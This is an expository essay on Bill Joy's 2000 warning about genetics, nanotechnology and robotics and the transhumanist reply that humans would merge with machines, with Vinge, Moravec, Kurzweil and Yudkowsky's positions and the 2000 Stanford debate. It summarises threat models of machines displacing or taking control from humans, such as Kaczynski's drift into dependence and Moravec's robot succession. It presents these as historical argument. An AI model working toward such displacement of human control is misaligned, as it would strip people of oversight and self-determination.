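# Bill Joy's 2000 warning and the reply that humans would merge with the machines

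## The ideas in place before 2000: machine successors, merger and the Singularity

In April 2000 Bill Joy, chief scientist of the computer company Sun Microsystems, argued in the magazine *Wired* that robotics, genetic engineering and nanotechnology (building machines at the scale of molecules) could end the human species, and that researchers should give up some of the work. The inventor Ray Kurzweil, the philosopher Max More and others replied that humans would become the machines rather than be replaced by them. A small literature of the 1990s, written in part by people who later argued with Joy, had already made the case for expecting machines to outthink people within a few decades, so neither side had to make it from scratch.

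### Vinge's Singularity

The event they expected got its name, the Singularity, from Vernor Vinge, a mathematician at San Diego State University who also wrote science fiction. In *The Coming Technological Singularity*, a paper for a NASA-sponsored symposium, Vinge (1993) predicted that people would have the means to create superhuman intelligence within thirty years, and said he would be surprised if it happened before 2005 or after 2030. He took the mechanism from the statistician I. J. Good. Designing machines is an intellectual activity, so a machine that beats humans at every intellectual activity will also design better machines than they can, and its successor should arrive sooner than it did. Vinge used the name for the point at which he thought people's models of the future would fail.

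John von Neumann had used the word "singularity" in conversation in the 1950s, apparently to mean ordinary progress getting faster and faster. Vinge insisted on a narrower meaning in which superhuman intelligence was essential, and he thought that without it there would only be a glut of technical riches.

Vinge was less sure of the hardware than his dates suggest. At a workshop in August 1992, most participants accepted an estimate that computers would match the brain's raw power in ten to forty years. A minority suspected that single neurons compute far more than generally believed, which could mean that the computers of 1992 were ten orders of magnitude less powerful than the brain. Vinge wrote that in that case there might never be a Singularity. He also expected the software to be so tricky that self-aware machines would not be possible until hardware was substantially more powerful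 than a brain.

People usually imagined that superhuman intelligence would come from an AI project. Vinge described a second route, which he called intelligence amplification: making humans smarter through networks and better interfaces with computers. He thought this was very likely much easier, because evolution has already solved the hardest development problems in humans, and building on what exists ought to be easier than first finding out what a mind is and then constructing one. He guessed that a PhD with a good workstation could already get top marks on any written intelligence test. He also wanted chess tournaments to admit teams of humans and computers, and he thought the Internet might reach the Singularity before anything else did.

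This argument is about where to start. It implies that amplified humans would begin with a lead, but leaves open whether they would keep it once the machine half of the team could work without them.

Vinge had also hoped that amplification would be the safer road, but admitted he could not show that it was. One of his reviewers pointed out that enhancing individuals creates a rather sinister elite. Humans carry millions of years of evolved competitiveness, Vinge wrote, and a mind built from nothing might be more benign than one with "a kernel based on fang and talon". Still, he thought the best possible outcome would be for humans to become their own successors. He had therefore expressed the hope behind the merger reply seven years before Joy wrote.

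### Two books and one hardware forecast

The estimate of ten to forty years came from *Mind Children* (1988), by Hans Moravec, a roboticist at Carnegie Mellon University. He returned to the subject a decade later in *Robot: Mere Machine to Transcendent Mind*. Kurzweil's *The Age of Spiritual Machines* came out within months of *Robot*, in 1999, and Joy read both before he wrote his essay.

Moravec (1998), in *When will computer hardware match the human brain*, based his estimate of the brain's computing power on the retina, because researchers understood its circuits fairly well and robot vision programs did a comparable job. About a million nerve fibres leave the retina, each signalling edges or movement in its own patch of the image about ten times a second. A vision program needs about 100 computer instructions for each such detection, so matching the retina takes a billion instructions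 a second, or 1,000 MIPS (million instructions per second). The brain is about 100,000 times as large as the retina, so matching it should take 100 million MIPS, or 10^14 instructions a second. Moravec (1998), in *Power and Presence*, a preview of a chapter of *Robot*, gave the same figure and specified "efficient computation". The scaling depends on two assumptions that nobody could check at the time: that the rest of the brain does about as much work for its size as the retina does, and that programmers could imitate it with equally efficient code.

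Kurzweil estimated the brain's computing power from its connections. It has about a hundred trillion of them, all working at once, and he credited it with 20 million billion (2 × 10^16) calculations a second, or 200 per connection. According to *'Human' machines*, a 1999 report in The Christian Science Monitor, he expected a $1,000 computer to match the brain by 2020 to 2025. In *The Singularity*, a March 2001 Edge talk, he still expected this to take about twenty years.

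Kurzweil's figure is 200 times Moravec's, yet the abstract of Moravec's 1998 paper also predicted that cheap machines would have the necessary hardware in the 2020s. Exponential growth makes the disagreement look small. At an *Information Technology Symposium* (2000), the critic Edward Rothstein suggested to Kurzweil that the brain might be many orders of magnitude more intricate than he supposed. Kurzweil answered that an error of a factor of a thousand would delay his forecast by nine years, and a factor of a billion by twenty-six. On that reckoning, the gap between him and Moravec amounts to about seven years. This is a good answer if greater intricacy means more calculations. But faster chips do not obviously help if it means that nobody knows how the brain is organised, and Kurzweil granted in the Edge talk that the software was the more controversial half of his forecast.

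The two men had different ideas about where that software would come from, which partly explains why they predicted different futures from the same hardware. In a discussion of his paper on the website of the Institute for Ethics and Emerging Technologies (1998), Moravec said that the founders of AI had dealt only with the conscious surface of thought, although most human competence is unconscious. He proposed to evolve robots from the bottom up, in several stages that would parallel the evolution of the brain. In *Rise of the Robots*, he predicted that the result would begin to rival human intelligence by 2050, at least two decades after the hardware became cheap. This process would produce a separate line of creatures, which Moravec thought of as humanity's offspring (hence the title of his 1988 book). He expected them to succeed biological humans as the leading form of intelligence and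 did not think this a catastrophe.

Kurzweil wanted to get the software for AI by scanning the brain and working out how it computes. His dates were closer together: the ability to scan a whole brain by 2020 to 2025, a machine that could pass for a human in conversation by 2029, and people copying their own minds into computers in the 2030s. A scanner that could read brains well enough to build an AI from them would be nearly good enough to copy a particular person's mind. The tools for AI and for merger would therefore arrive at roughly the same time, which makes joining the machines look natural. Nothing guarantees that they would arrive together on Moravec's route.

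The difference between Moravec and Kurzweil is partly one of emphasis. In *Mind Children*, Moravec had described copying a human mind into a machine, and Kurzweil's forecast does not rule out a machine intelligence with no person in it.

### Three forms of merger

Merger is a loose word. It covered at least three technologies, and they make very different demands.

An implant is an electronic device that passes signals to and from neurons through electrodes. Mark Plus jokingly defined one in 1991 as a remedy for "a neurological deficiency, such as normal human intelligence", in the *Lexicon of Terms*, a glossary of much of the vocabulary of the Extropians, the movement around More. Vinge thought a link of 100 bits a second would help stroke patients, and that the surgeon might not need to pick the neurons precisely, because the brain learns. Tapping the optic nerve could give about a million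 bits a second, but only with a detailed knowledge of how vision is wired and an enormous web of precisely placed electrodes. He called adding a new channel to the brain, rather than using an existing one, "vastly more intractable". His best suggestion, which could not help anyone already born, was to have the grid of receivers in place while an embryo's brain was forming, beginning with animals.

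Nanobots, robots small enough to travel through the brain's capillaries, would avoid the surgery. Billions of them would exchange signals with nearby neurons and with external computers. Researchers would first have to learn how to manufacture, power and steer them and keep the immune system from attacking them, and would still need to work out what the neurons' signals mean. Kurzweil (2005), in *The Singularity Is Near*, devoted sections to nanobots in the bloodstream and to scanning the brain with them. Nanobots are awkward for a reply to Joy because they require advanced nanotechnology, one of the three fields whose dangers he was warning about, so people would have to survive its arrival before they could use it to merge with machines.

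Uploading, which Joy calls "downloading", means copying a person's mind from the brain into a computer. In a lexicon of extropian terms, More (2001) defined it as the transfer of a personality, with its memories, knowledge, values and desires, to a synthetic computing device, where the personality would be easier to upgrade and back up. Uploading needs a sufficiently detailed scan of the whole brain, a working model of how each part behaves, and a computer able to run the result. It does not strictly need a theory of thought, because what extropians called blind or brute-force uploading would simulate the scanned neural patterns directly, with few or no changes, even if no one understood them.

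Uploading also differs from the rest because it leaves no slow neurons in place. Kurzweil estimated that neurons perform their basic operations several million times more slowly than electronic circuits. A person with an implant or nanobots in the brain still has those neurons, so any gain has to come from the machine part. Kurzweil accepted this, and expected the nonbiological portion of human intelligence to be trillions of trillions of times more powerful than unaided human intelligence by the end of the century.

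Whether an upload is the same person as the original depends on what makes someone the same person over time. Kurzweil, who called himself a "patternist", held that a person is a pattern of information, which can move from a brain to a computer. On the rival theory, a person stays the same through physical continuity, so a scan produces somebody else and uploading looks much like Moravec's succession.

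### Extropians and singularitarians

More coined "extropian" in 1988 for someone who seeks to overcome human limits, live indefinitely and become more intelligent. The word comes from "extropy", a term invented as the opposite of entropy. Extropians were one branch of transhumanism, the view that people should use science and technology to take human evolution beyond its present form. Timelines Wiki's *Timeline of transhumanism* dates More's development of the philosophy to the late 1980s and the Extropy Institute to the 1990s. Much of the movement's debate took place on its mailing list. The movement was strongly libertarian, which helps explain how its members would react to a proposal to stop research.

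The word "singularitarian" came out of the same circle. *Singularitarianism* (steven0461, Trenor and Kaj_Sotala, 2013), an entry in the wiki of the forum LessWrong, credits Mark Plus with coining it. In the Alignment Forum version of the entry, Eliezer Yudkowsky recalls that Plus "didn't do much with it" and gave him ownership of the word when he asked.

Yudkowsky (2000), a young AI theorist who wanted to build a movement, redefined "singularitarian" in *The Singularitarian Principles*, dated 1 January 2000 and revised in April 2001. He gave the older meaning as someone who advocates the idea that technological progress will cause a singularity, and changed it to someone who believes that creating greater-than-human intelligence is desirable "and who works to that end". Expecting the Singularity was no longer enough, as Worley also told newcomers in *Singularitarian FAQ*. Yudkowsky also required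 a singularitarian to be willing to share the fate of the rest of humanity. This excluded anyone who hoped to be the first upload and leave everybody else behind, even though such a person was working for a Singularity.

This definition does not require AI, and Yudkowsky listed "neurohacking" and links between neurons and computers among the acceptable technologies. He clearly preferred AI, though, and on the same day he announced *The Plan to Singularity* (2000), a programme for reaching the Singularity by building AI first. The group was small and unsettled. Yudkowsky (2000) mentioned in *Simplify! A modest proposal* that in September 2000 one member was asking for a formal vote on whether they should be "Singularians" instead.

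Kurzweil took up the word in 2005, in a chapter titled "Ich bin ein Singularitarian", and gave it a third meaning. His singularitarian is someone who understands the Singularity and has reflected on what it implies for his or her own life. The definition no longer includes a duty to work for it. He also defined the Singularity differently, as a period when technological change is so rapid that it transforms human life irreversibly, and described it as the culmination of a merger between human thinking and technology. This is closer to von Neumann's remark than to Vinge's use of the term. In a letter to *Dr. Dobb's Journal* in March 2000, which he reposted in *What is the singularity* (2001), Yudkowsky had already objected to definitions of that kind because the term's historical meaning was not the rushing pace of change.

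Calling Kurzweil and More singularitarians when they answered Joy in 2000 applies a later usage to that year. The people who then used the name for themselves were a different and smaller group. More was an extropian. When he updated his lexicon in December 2001, he mentioned "singularitarian" as an obvious term he had yet to add, and his entry for the Singularity listed AI as one cause among several, alongside nanotechnology and neuroscience. Either man might have passed Yudkowsky's test on a generous reading, since both wanted greater-than-human intelligence and promoted the technologies for it. But applying the label to both groups obscures a disagreement over whether people would merge with machines as the machines improved, or somebody would build a safe AI first and merger would come afterwards, if at all.

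### Four comparisons of speed

Much of the dispute between Joy and his critics depends on how fast one thing moves compared with another. Writings from before or around the time of his essay already contained rough versions of four such comparisons.

The merger reply depends most directly on how fast human enhancement advances relative to separate AI. Merging protects people from being overtaken only if enhancement keeps up or reaches superhuman intelligence first. If a superhuman AI arrives ten years before a good brain interface, people will merge on whatever terms that AI allows.

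The dates of the predicted events depended on both hardware and software, which advance separately. Moravec and Kurzweil could extend a curve for computing power, and Kurzweil supported the projection with his law of accelerating returns, the claim that technological progress itself speeds up. Neither had a comparable curve for progress in working out what software to run.

The risk from a dangerous technology depends on how long it exists before its antidote. Extropians called runaway self-replicating nanomachines "grey goo" and the protective nanomachines that would stop them "blue goo". Yudkowsky did not trust the blue goo to win. He believed that nanotechnology would inevitably lead to a very short war across the whole planet, so he thought AI had to be built first.

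Opinion before Joy was most one-sided on technology and social control. Yudkowsky argued that banning nanotechnology in the industrial democracies would hand it to rogue states or terrorists, although he favoured stopping the spread of dangerous technologies once they existed, as with nuclear weapons. Vinge thought that even governments in deadly fear of the Singularity could not halt progress towards it, because every advance in automation brings such an economic and military advantage that banning it only ensures somebody else gets it first. His one example of a law against thinking machines came from Frank Herbert's novel *Dune*, and he gave no historical case of a ban that had failed.

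## Joy's essay of April 2000 and its argument

Vinge thought that nobody could halt the technology, but Joy thought that people could if they acted soon. In *Why the future doesn't need us*, Joy (2000) proposed limiting the development of technologies that are too dangerous by limiting the pursuit of certain kinds of knowledge, which he called relinquishment. He was an unlikely person to suggest this, having written much of the Berkeley version of the Unix operating system, designed microprocessors and co-chaired a presidential commission on the future of information technology. He spent several paragraphs showing that he was no Luddite.

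### The hotel bar, Kaczynski and Moravec

Joy dated his unease to a technology conference in the autumn of 1998. He was in the hotel bar with John Searle, a Berkeley philosopher who studies consciousness, when Kurzweil came over and resumed an argument that he and Searle had begun on a panel. Kurzweil said that technology would improve at an accelerating rate and that people would become robots or fuse with them. Searle said this could not happen, because the robots could not be conscious. Joy had always thought of sentient robots as science fiction, but now someone whose record he respected was telling him that they were near. Kurzweil gave him a partial preprint of *The Age of Spiritual Machines*, and after reading it Joy was sure that Kurzweil was understating the chance of a bad outcome. Joy's worry therefore began with the idea of merger, which Kurzweil had proposed before Joy published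 his essay.

The passage in the preprint that most disturbed Joy was a quotation from Theodore Kaczynski, the Unabomber, though readers of the book learn who wrote it only when they turn the page. Kaczynski's bombs killed three people and gravely injured Joy's friend David Gelernter, a computer scientist.

Kaczynski supposes that machines can do everything better than people. Either the machines make all their own decisions, or people keep control of them. In the first case, he expects people to let machines decide more and more because the machines' decisions give better results, not because people deliberately hand over power or the machines seize it. Society meanwhile grows so complicated that no human can make the necessary decisions intelligently, and by then switching the machines off would amount to suicide. In the second case, a tiny elite controls the machines and no longer needs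 anyone else's labour. It might exterminate the rest of humanity or look after them kindly, in which case they would have the status of domestic animals.

Joy called the bombings criminally insane but said he saw some merit in the reasoning. The drift into dependence does not require hostile or fast machines, and it could take a century.

Joy also drew on Moravec's *Robot*. Moravec wrote that when the isthmus of Panama rose and joined the Americas, northern placental mammals took only a few thousand years to eliminate almost all the southern marsupials, although their metabolisms and nervous systems were only slightly more effective. He argued that robots would do the same to humans in a completely free market. Robot industries would compete with each other for matter, energy and space, raising prices until biological humans could not afford to live.

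Moravec added that markets are not fully free, and that governments could tax the robots' output and support people in high style, perhaps for a long while. Joy quoted this too, but he called the whole scenario a textbook dystopia and moved quickly to Moravec's conclusion that robots will eventually succeed us. *The Age of Robots* (Moravec, 1993), a forerunner of the chapter, discusses the interlude at much greater length. In it, Moravec expected voters to lower the retirement age towards birth, pay everyone a pension from taxes on robot industries, and have the law built into the software of robot companies.

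Moravec also wanted to restrict merger. He thought a human without such built-in laws could become "seriously dangerous" as an extensible robot, so anyone who wished to exceed broad human limits would have to give up police protection, the subsidised income, the vote and the right to live on Earth. Joy picked out a similar remark from *Robot* but unfortunately did not develop it. Those who merge first may be a threat to everyone who has not, and this objection to merger does not depend on whether a merged person is still human.

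Merging with machines answers Moravec's argument better than it answers Kaczynski's. Moravec describes two populations in competition, and a person can in principle escape by joining the stronger one. Kaczynski warns of dependence on machines, and a person who needs an implant to think is about as dependent on them as anyone can be.

### Self-replication and knowledge

Joy's own contribution was to point out that the products of genetics, nanotechnology and robotics (GNR) can all copy themselves. A bomb explodes once, but one engineered organism, nanobot or robot can become many. He knew about replication from computer networks, where at worst it disables a machine or takes down a service, and he thought it could do far more damage in the physical world. He told Joel Garreau of The Washington Post that recalling such a product would be as easy as eradicating all the mosquitoes (report reprinted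 in Atlee, *Are we awake yet?*, 2000).

Joy also argued that individuals would be able to do the damage. Nuclear weapons had required closely guarded information and raw materials that were effectively unobtainable, and biological and chemical weapons programmes had tended to need large-scale activities. With genetics, nanotechnology and robotics (GNR), he thought knowledge alone would be enough, and anyone can copy knowledge. He called the result "knowledge-enabled mass destruction" and expected it to come more from rogue individuals than from rogue states. Companies were also developing these technologies for profit, whereas governments had developed most of the earlier weapons in their own laboratories.

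The claim fits genetic engineering best. Joy especially feared a "White Plague", named after Frank Herbert's novel about a molecular biologist who releases a selective disease to avenge his murdered family. He remarked that we are lucky Kaczynski was a mathematician and not a molecular biologist. But someone with the design for a plague also needs equipment and skill, and Joy did not estimate how quickly these would become cheap.

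Joy relied on Eric Drexler's book *Engines of Creation* for his discussion of nanotechnology. Drexler had described artificial bacteria that could outcompete real ones and reduce the biosphere to dust in days, "at least if we make no preparation". Making them would require an assembler, a machine that builds things molecule by molecule. Nobody had built one yet, so the number of people it would take could only be guessed.

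Of Joy's three technologies, robotics fits his fear of a lone attacker least well. The robots that Moravec expected to succeed humans would come out of a large, competitive industry and would not need a madman to release them. Joy also feared a successor species, but that fear shares little with the first besides self-replication.

### The dates, and the software

The argument is urgent only if the dangers are close. Joy put a date, or at least a rough order, on most of them.

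| What Joy expected | When | The grounds he gave |
|---|---|---|
| Profound changes in biology | Imminent | US regulators had already approved about 50 engineered crops for unlimited release |
| Assemblers | Quite likely within 20 years | Molecular electronics would mature within the decade, make a great deal of money and attract investment |
| Computers a million times as powerful as the PCs of 2000 | By 2030 | Molecular electronics would keep Moore's law going |
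| An intelligent robot | Possible by 2030 | The same growth in computing power |
| A robot species | A small step later | An intelligent robot could make evolved copies of itself |
| Uncontrolled self-replication | Possibly suddenly | The last step in proving a technology need not be large and hard; the cloning of a mammal had been a surprise |

Most of this depends on Moore's law, the observation that the number of transistors on a chip doubles at regular intervals. Until 1999 Joy believed it might hold only to about 2010, when chips would begin to reach physical limits. Then the physicist Brosl Hasslacher told him that molecular electronics, in which individual molecules do the work of transistors, had become practical, and Joy concluded that progress could continue at the same rate or faster for another thirty years. His estimate that computers would become a million times as powerful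 follows from the usual doubling time of 18 months, since thirty years contain 20 such periods and 2^20 is 1,048,576. If doubling took two years, there would be only 15 doublings and computers would become about 33,000 times as powerful.

Joy thought that a million-fold gain in computing power would be sufficient for what Kurzweil and Moravec envisioned. At a Stanford symposium that spring, *Will Spiritual Robots Replace Humanity by 2100?*, Moravec said that about 1,000 MIPS had become available for robots. A million times that is 10^15 instructions a second, which is ten times Moravec's estimate for the brain and a twentieth of Kurzweil's. By these estimates, the gain would be enough for Moravec's robots, but Kurzweil's would need another six or seven years of doubling.

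Building an intelligent robot is a different problem from building a faster computer, and Joy's date for the robot had moved. In October 1999 he gave a short version of the essay as a talk to the American Academy of Arts and Sciences. In the printed version of the talk, *Technology and Humanity Reach A Crossroads*, Joy (2000) expected the million-fold increase in computing power by 2029 but said only that people might well create an AI that exceeds their own intelligence "within the next century". That is compatible with the essay, because he never said that the robot was likely by 2030. Still, he had gone from a century to thirty years without offering any new reason to think that programmers would know what to run on the machines.

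Joy had spent twenty years trying to make computers reliable and wrote that they were not nearly there yet. He had never felt that he was designing an intelligent machine when he worked on software and microprocessors, because everything was so fragile and so clearly unable to think. He had therefore always assumed that intelligent robots were a long way off. In the essay he drew a different lesson from the same experience. He argued that people overestimate their ability to design things, so the future would probably turn out worse than the enthusiasts imagined.

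That follows if software can be good enough to be dangerous while it is still too poor to be safe. This is plausible for grey goo, since a replicator that consumes everything does not have to be clever. It is less plausible for a robot that designs improved versions of itself, which would need a vast amount of working software. Bad software should make accidents more likely but also delay the robot species, and Joy considered only the first effect.

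### Hillis's reply and the objection to merger

Joy flew to Los Angeles to discuss his worries over dinner with Danny Hillis, a cofounder of the supercomputer company Thinking Machines, whose knowledge of the physical and information sciences he respected more than anyone else's. Hillis, responding specifically to Kurzweil's picture of humans merging with robots, said that the changes would come gradually and that people would get used to them. Joy was not wholly surprised, because he had seen Hillis quoted in Kurzweil's book as saying he would accept a silicon body if it let him live to 200. The essay thus included a version of the merger reply before any critic could make it.

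Joy's essay contained two good answers to Hillis. In Kaczynski's passage, people lose control because every step is small and they get used to it, so gradual change is not reassuring. Near the end of the essay, Joy also argued that the breakthrough to self-replication could come suddenly, in which case people might have no time to get used to it. He used neither argument against Hillis, and wrote instead that Hillis seemed to be at peace with the process and that he himself was not.

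Joy later returned to the subject for two sentences. He asked how likely it was that people "downloaded" into their technology would still be themselves, or even human. He answered that a robot's life would probably not resemble human life in any way we can understand, that robots would not be our children at all, and that "our humanity may well be lost".

Whether an upload is the same person as before, whether it is human, and whether robots count as humanity's children are separate questions. Somebody might survive uploading but no longer be human, for instance, and might not mind. Joy gave no reason for his answer to any of these questions. Searle had offered him one in the bar by saying that robots cannot be conscious, which would mean that an upload is nobody, but Joy reported the remark without saying whether he agreed. (Much of the detailed philosophical work on the identity of uploads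 came later.) His objection also applies only to uploading. He mentioned implanted devices as "intimations" of it, but a person with a brain implant still has a brain, and it is not obvious why such a person would stop being human.

Joy also did not ask whether merged humans would keep pace with the machines. His objection concerns identity, so it would stand even if enhancement advanced as fast as AI. A reader who thinks of a person as a pattern of information, as Kurzweil did, can easily reject this objection, and Joy offered no other argument on this point.

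Later in the essay, Joy raised other objections to merging with machines. The French writer Jacques Attali had described four utopias that people pursue: Eternity, Liberty, Equality and Fraternity. Joy classed near immortality through robotics with Eternity and said he would prefer Fraternity, which rests on altruism. He also warned, in a single sentence, that the pursuit of near immortality brings a "commensurate increase in the risk of extinction". This warning is a much better argument than the one about humanity being lost, because people would have to survive the technologies Joy feared before they could merge.

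### The odds of extinction

Joy did not estimate the probability of human extinction himself, but he cited two other people's views. He wrote that the philosopher John Leslie had concluded that the risk is at least 30 per cent, and that Kurzweil believed we have "a better than even chance of making it through", though Kurzweil added that people had always accused him of being an optimist.

Joy left out the period to which Leslie's figure applies. The Stanford engineer Ronald Bracewell, reviewing Leslie's book in Times Higher Education (*Apocalypse sooner or later*, 1996), reported that Leslie was inclined to call humanity's chance of surviving the next five centuries "encouragingly high, perhaps as high as 70 per cent". If the risk were constant, it would be about 7 per cent a century, or 2 per cent over the thirty years that concerned Joy. Bracewell also complained that Leslie had not combined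 his separate risks into a total, although actuaries have standard methods for doing so.

In *The end is nigh*, Leslie (1996) put the risk of human extinction within five centuries at 40 per cent. He had raised his estimate from about 5 per cent because of the doomsday argument, which the cosmologist Brandon Carter discovered. If humanity survives for many more centuries or colonises the galaxy, people alive today are among a tiny, exceptionally early fraction of all humans. Leslie held that we should be reluctant to think ourselves so exceptional, and should therefore take early extinction more seriously than the known dangers alone would suggest. Most of his estimate thus comes from this argument, and little from examining particular technologies. He also thought that grey goo was probably two or three centuries away.

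Leslie's number therefore does not support Joy's timetable, though someone who accepted both Leslie's method and Joy's dates would presumably want a higher number. Kurzweil gave no period for his estimate either, and "making it through" could mean several things. His estimate is still startling from the best-known advocate of merger, because it allows for a nearly even chance of failure.

### Why neither escape nor shields would do

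Joy reported that some serious people proposed leaving Earth as quickly as possible and colonising the galaxy with self-replicating probes. He wrote that this might be necessary by the middle of the century if Kurzweil and Moravec were right. He asked who would take responsibility for the people left behind, most of humanity. He also thought that those who left would probably take the problem with them.

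The alternative was to stay and build defences. Drexler had proposed a shield, of the kind extropians called blue goo, that would act as an immune system for the biosphere. Joy answered that nothing could prevent the shield from developing autoimmune problems and attacking the biosphere. He also recalled the Strategic Defense Initiative, the Reagan administration's plan for a shield against nuclear missiles. The writer Arthur C. Clarke had dismissed the idea of a national shield as nonsense. Joy extended his conclusion to all three fields, arguing that their technologies were too powerful to shield against "in the time frame of interest" and that the side effects of developing shields would be at least as dangerous as the technologies themselves.

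Joy gave very little support for his claim about time. The time frame is presumably the decades up to 2030, but he did not estimate how long it takes to develop a defence against an engineered disease, or compare that with how long it takes to design the disease. The essay's only date for any defence comes from Clarke, who suspected that a total defence against missiles might be possible "in a century or so", and that the technology for it would produce far worse weapons as a by-product. At Stanford, Moravec replied that a thousand times as many people would work against an engineered disease as had created it.

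Joy's claim about side effects does not depend on speed. It is fairly strong for nanotechnology, because Drexler's shield would itself consist of powerful machines loose in the biosphere, but weak for genetics, because a vaccine is not normally as dangerous as a plague.

Joy rejected escape and shields, and called relinquishment the only realistic alternative he could see. He treated merging with the machines as a dream that people might pursue for immortality, and did not consider it as a way to survive the machines.

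### The case for relinquishment

Joy's precedent for restraint was the United States' decision to abandon the development of biological weapons, unilaterally and without preconditions. According to Joy, the government realised that such weapons take enormous effort to create but are easy to duplicate, so rogue nations or terrorists could get them. A country in that position is more secure if it does not develop them. Countries then agreed to this kind of restraint by treaty, in the Biological Weapons Convention of 1972 and the Chemical Weapons Convention of 1993.

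The reasoning applies well to an engineered plague or a nanotechnological replicator if the first design is the hard part. It also partly answers the objection that somebody else will build the thing anyway, because they may find it much harder without your results to copy. It applies badly to products that people want to buy, as Joy largely admitted. He wrote that in 1945 it was reasonably easy to separate military from commercial uses of nuclear technology, and inspectors could measure radioactivity. The military and commercial uses of genetics, nanotechnology and robotics (GNR) can't be separated in that way.

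Joy wanted verification similar to that for biological weapons but on an unprecedented scale, covering cyberspace as well as physical facilities. Companies would presumably need new protection for their intellectual property before they accepted it. He also wanted scientists and engineers to adopt a code resembling the Hippocratic oath and to report violations even at high personal cost. He expected strong resistance to the loss of privacy and freedom of action.

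Joy did not say which research should stop. If people could agree, as a species, on what they wanted and where they were going, he wrote, "then we might understand what we can and should relinquish". It is especially hard to guess which knowledge would be forbidden in robotics. By his own forecast, the deciding factor there was faster computers, and he worked for a company that made them. He did write that he would be morally obligated to stop working on software if he came to believe that making it more reliable made the world more dangerous, and that he could imagine such a day.

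Joy used the history of the atomic bomb to show how quickly he thought control would be needed. The United States proposed international control to the United Nations in June 1946, less than a year after the first test, but the proposal failed, and the Soviet Union exploded its own bomb in 1949. The Pugwash Conferences, where scientists discuss arms control, began in 1957, which he considered roughly fifteen years too late. Because an arms race is very hard to end, he thought genetics, nanotechnology and robotics (GNR) had to be controlled before one began, and that the last chance to do so was "rapidly approaching". He did not say when that chance would come or estimate how long it would take to negotiate and set up inspections.

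Joy was no more definite in interviews. When Garreau asked how he personally would stop the progression, Joy said that Sun had always struggled with being an ethical innovator, then added, "I'm trailing off here." He told Markoff (2000), a New York Times reporter, that he doubted anyone could rein in commercial development.

### First reactions

The newspapers took the essay seriously, largely because of who had written it. Joy told Garreau that he meant it to recall Einstein's 1939 letter alerting President Roosevelt to the possibility of an atomic bomb. Markoff asked other technologists for their opinions. Nathan Myhrvold, on leave from his post as Microsoft's chief technology officer, replied that people had made apocalyptic predictions for as long as there had been technology, probably because change frightens them. Hillis was more sympathetic, and said that very few technologists try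 to look at the whole picture.

Reuters reported that executives at an industry conference in Arizona were divided. Steve Kirsch, the founder of the search company Infoseek, thought some research was moving too slowly and that people would die because of government restrictions on embryonic stem cell research. Steve Larsen of the software company Net Perceptions agreed with Joy that technologists fail to study the long-term implications of what they make.

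By early April Joy was complaining that the industry had shown no broad outpouring of concern and that ordinary people seemed better able to get the point. *Valley to Bill Joy* (Chaudhry, 2000) collected some of the replies. The nanotechnology researcher Ralph Merkle called relinquishment impossible, and foolish because other countries might develop the technology. John Koza, a professor of genetic programming, said that scientists had discussed all these issues in the early 1990s. Moravec told Chaudhry, "We will turn into robots. It's both inevitable and desirable." Joy thought this sort of fatalism was dangerous and said that people do not have to subject their moral choices to Darwinism.

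Postrel's *Joy, to the World* described the essay as a techno-celebrity's childish manifesto. The letters to *Wired* that a University of Washington course page reprinted alongside excerpts from Joy were much friendlier. In one of them, Scott McNealy, Sun's chief executive, suggested that Joy's record of predicting the future was a reason to spend more time on the issues. The essay also reached people already working for a Singularity. On the day The Post printed Garreau's report, a subscriber sent it to SL4, a mailing list used by Yudkowsky and other singularitarians. Greg A (2000), in *Re*, replied there in April that the answer was more automation, restrained enough to preserve our essential humanity.

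Joy continued to publicize his warning. In October, Dixon (2000), writing in *Manifest Technology*, counted at least one follow-up article or public talk a week and remarked that Joy still offered few practical remedies. The critics in these early reports attacked his temperament, his originality and his remedy, but none of them disputed that an intelligent robot might be possible by 2030.

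## How fast machine intelligence would arrive: the dispute of 2000–2001

Several people who knew AI well disputed the timetable in front of Joy. On 1 April 2000 Douglas Hofstadter, a cognitive scientist and the author of *Gödel, Escher, Bach*, held a public symposium at Stanford on whether spiritual robots would replace humanity by 2100. The books by Kurzweil and Moravec had prompted it. Engelbart (2000) forwarded the announcement in *Hofstadter's Saturday, April 1st, Special*. In it, the organisers wrote that the two books were not the works of crackpots, but called their scenarios "surrealistic". The main speakers were Kurzweil, Moravec, Joy and John Holland, who invented genetic algorithms (programs that improve by imitating natural selection). Merkle and Koza sat on the panel with Kevin Kelly, an editor at *Wired*, and the astronomer Frank Drake. An overflow crowd of 700 to 800 attended,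 according to *Will Spiritual Robots Replace Humanity by 2100?*, a report on the Ceptual Institute's website.

### Two debates at Stanford

In *Re: Hofstadter Symposium*, Mike Linksvayer (2000) told fellow extropians that he had heard two debates. In one, Kurzweil and Moravec expected machines to reach human-level intelligence quickly, while Holland and Koza expected it to take much longer. In the other, Joy argued for relinquishment with some support from Koza, and Merkle and Moravec argued against it with some support from Kurzweil.

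Joy, then, agreed on speed with the people who rejected his remedy, while Koza doubted that intelligent machines were near but had sympathy for relinquishment. Koza's views are consistent for anyone who worries more about plagues than about robots, and by Linksvayer's account Joy talked mostly about plagues that day. Joy argued that once anybody could engineer a pathogen in a basement, a few of the world's millions of dangerously disturbed people would be enough to cause a catastrophe. Linksvayer believed he heard Joy put the chance of human extinction at 30 to 50 per cent. The *Wired* essay gives no estimate of Joy's own.

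The debate over relinquishment made little progress. Joy pointed to arms control treaties and once suggested strict corporate liability, and Merkle replied with a design for nanomachines that cannot act without broadcast instructions. Late in the afternoon, Kurzweil read a mock press release in which Joy gave up all hardware and software development. Half an hour later, Kurzweil conceded that going full speed ahead on everything was probably naive.

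Hofstadter invited no one who thought intelligence requires a biological brain, so the panel argued about when and how machines would become intelligent, not whether they could.

### The law of accelerating returns

In *The Law of Accelerating Returns*, Kurzweil (2001) looked beyond Moore's law and argued that every evolutionary process, including technology, speeds up because each stage provides better tools for producing the next. Any particular method, such as shrinking transistors, follows an S-curve, improving slowly, then very quickly, then levelling off as it nears its limits. Engineers then switch to another method, which starts its own S-curve. Kurzweil plotted the computing speed per $1,000 of 49 calculators and computers and found five such methods in succession, beginning with electromechanical calculators. The time this speed took to double had also shrunk, from three years before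 1950 to two years in the 1950s and early 1960s, and to about one year by 2000. He expected Moore's law to end by 2019 and three-dimensional circuits to take over.

He backed this up with a small model. Let V be the computing power that a fixed sum buys, and W the world's knowledge of how to build computers. Kurzweil assumed that V is proportional to W, and that W grows at a rate proportional to V. Both then grow exponentially. He next supposed that spending on computers, N, also grows exponentially, and that W grows at a rate proportional to N × V. The growth rate itself now rises exponentially, which he called double exponential growth. (The formula he printed is actually the exponential of a quadratic, which grows more slowly, but his equations do have a double exponential solution.)

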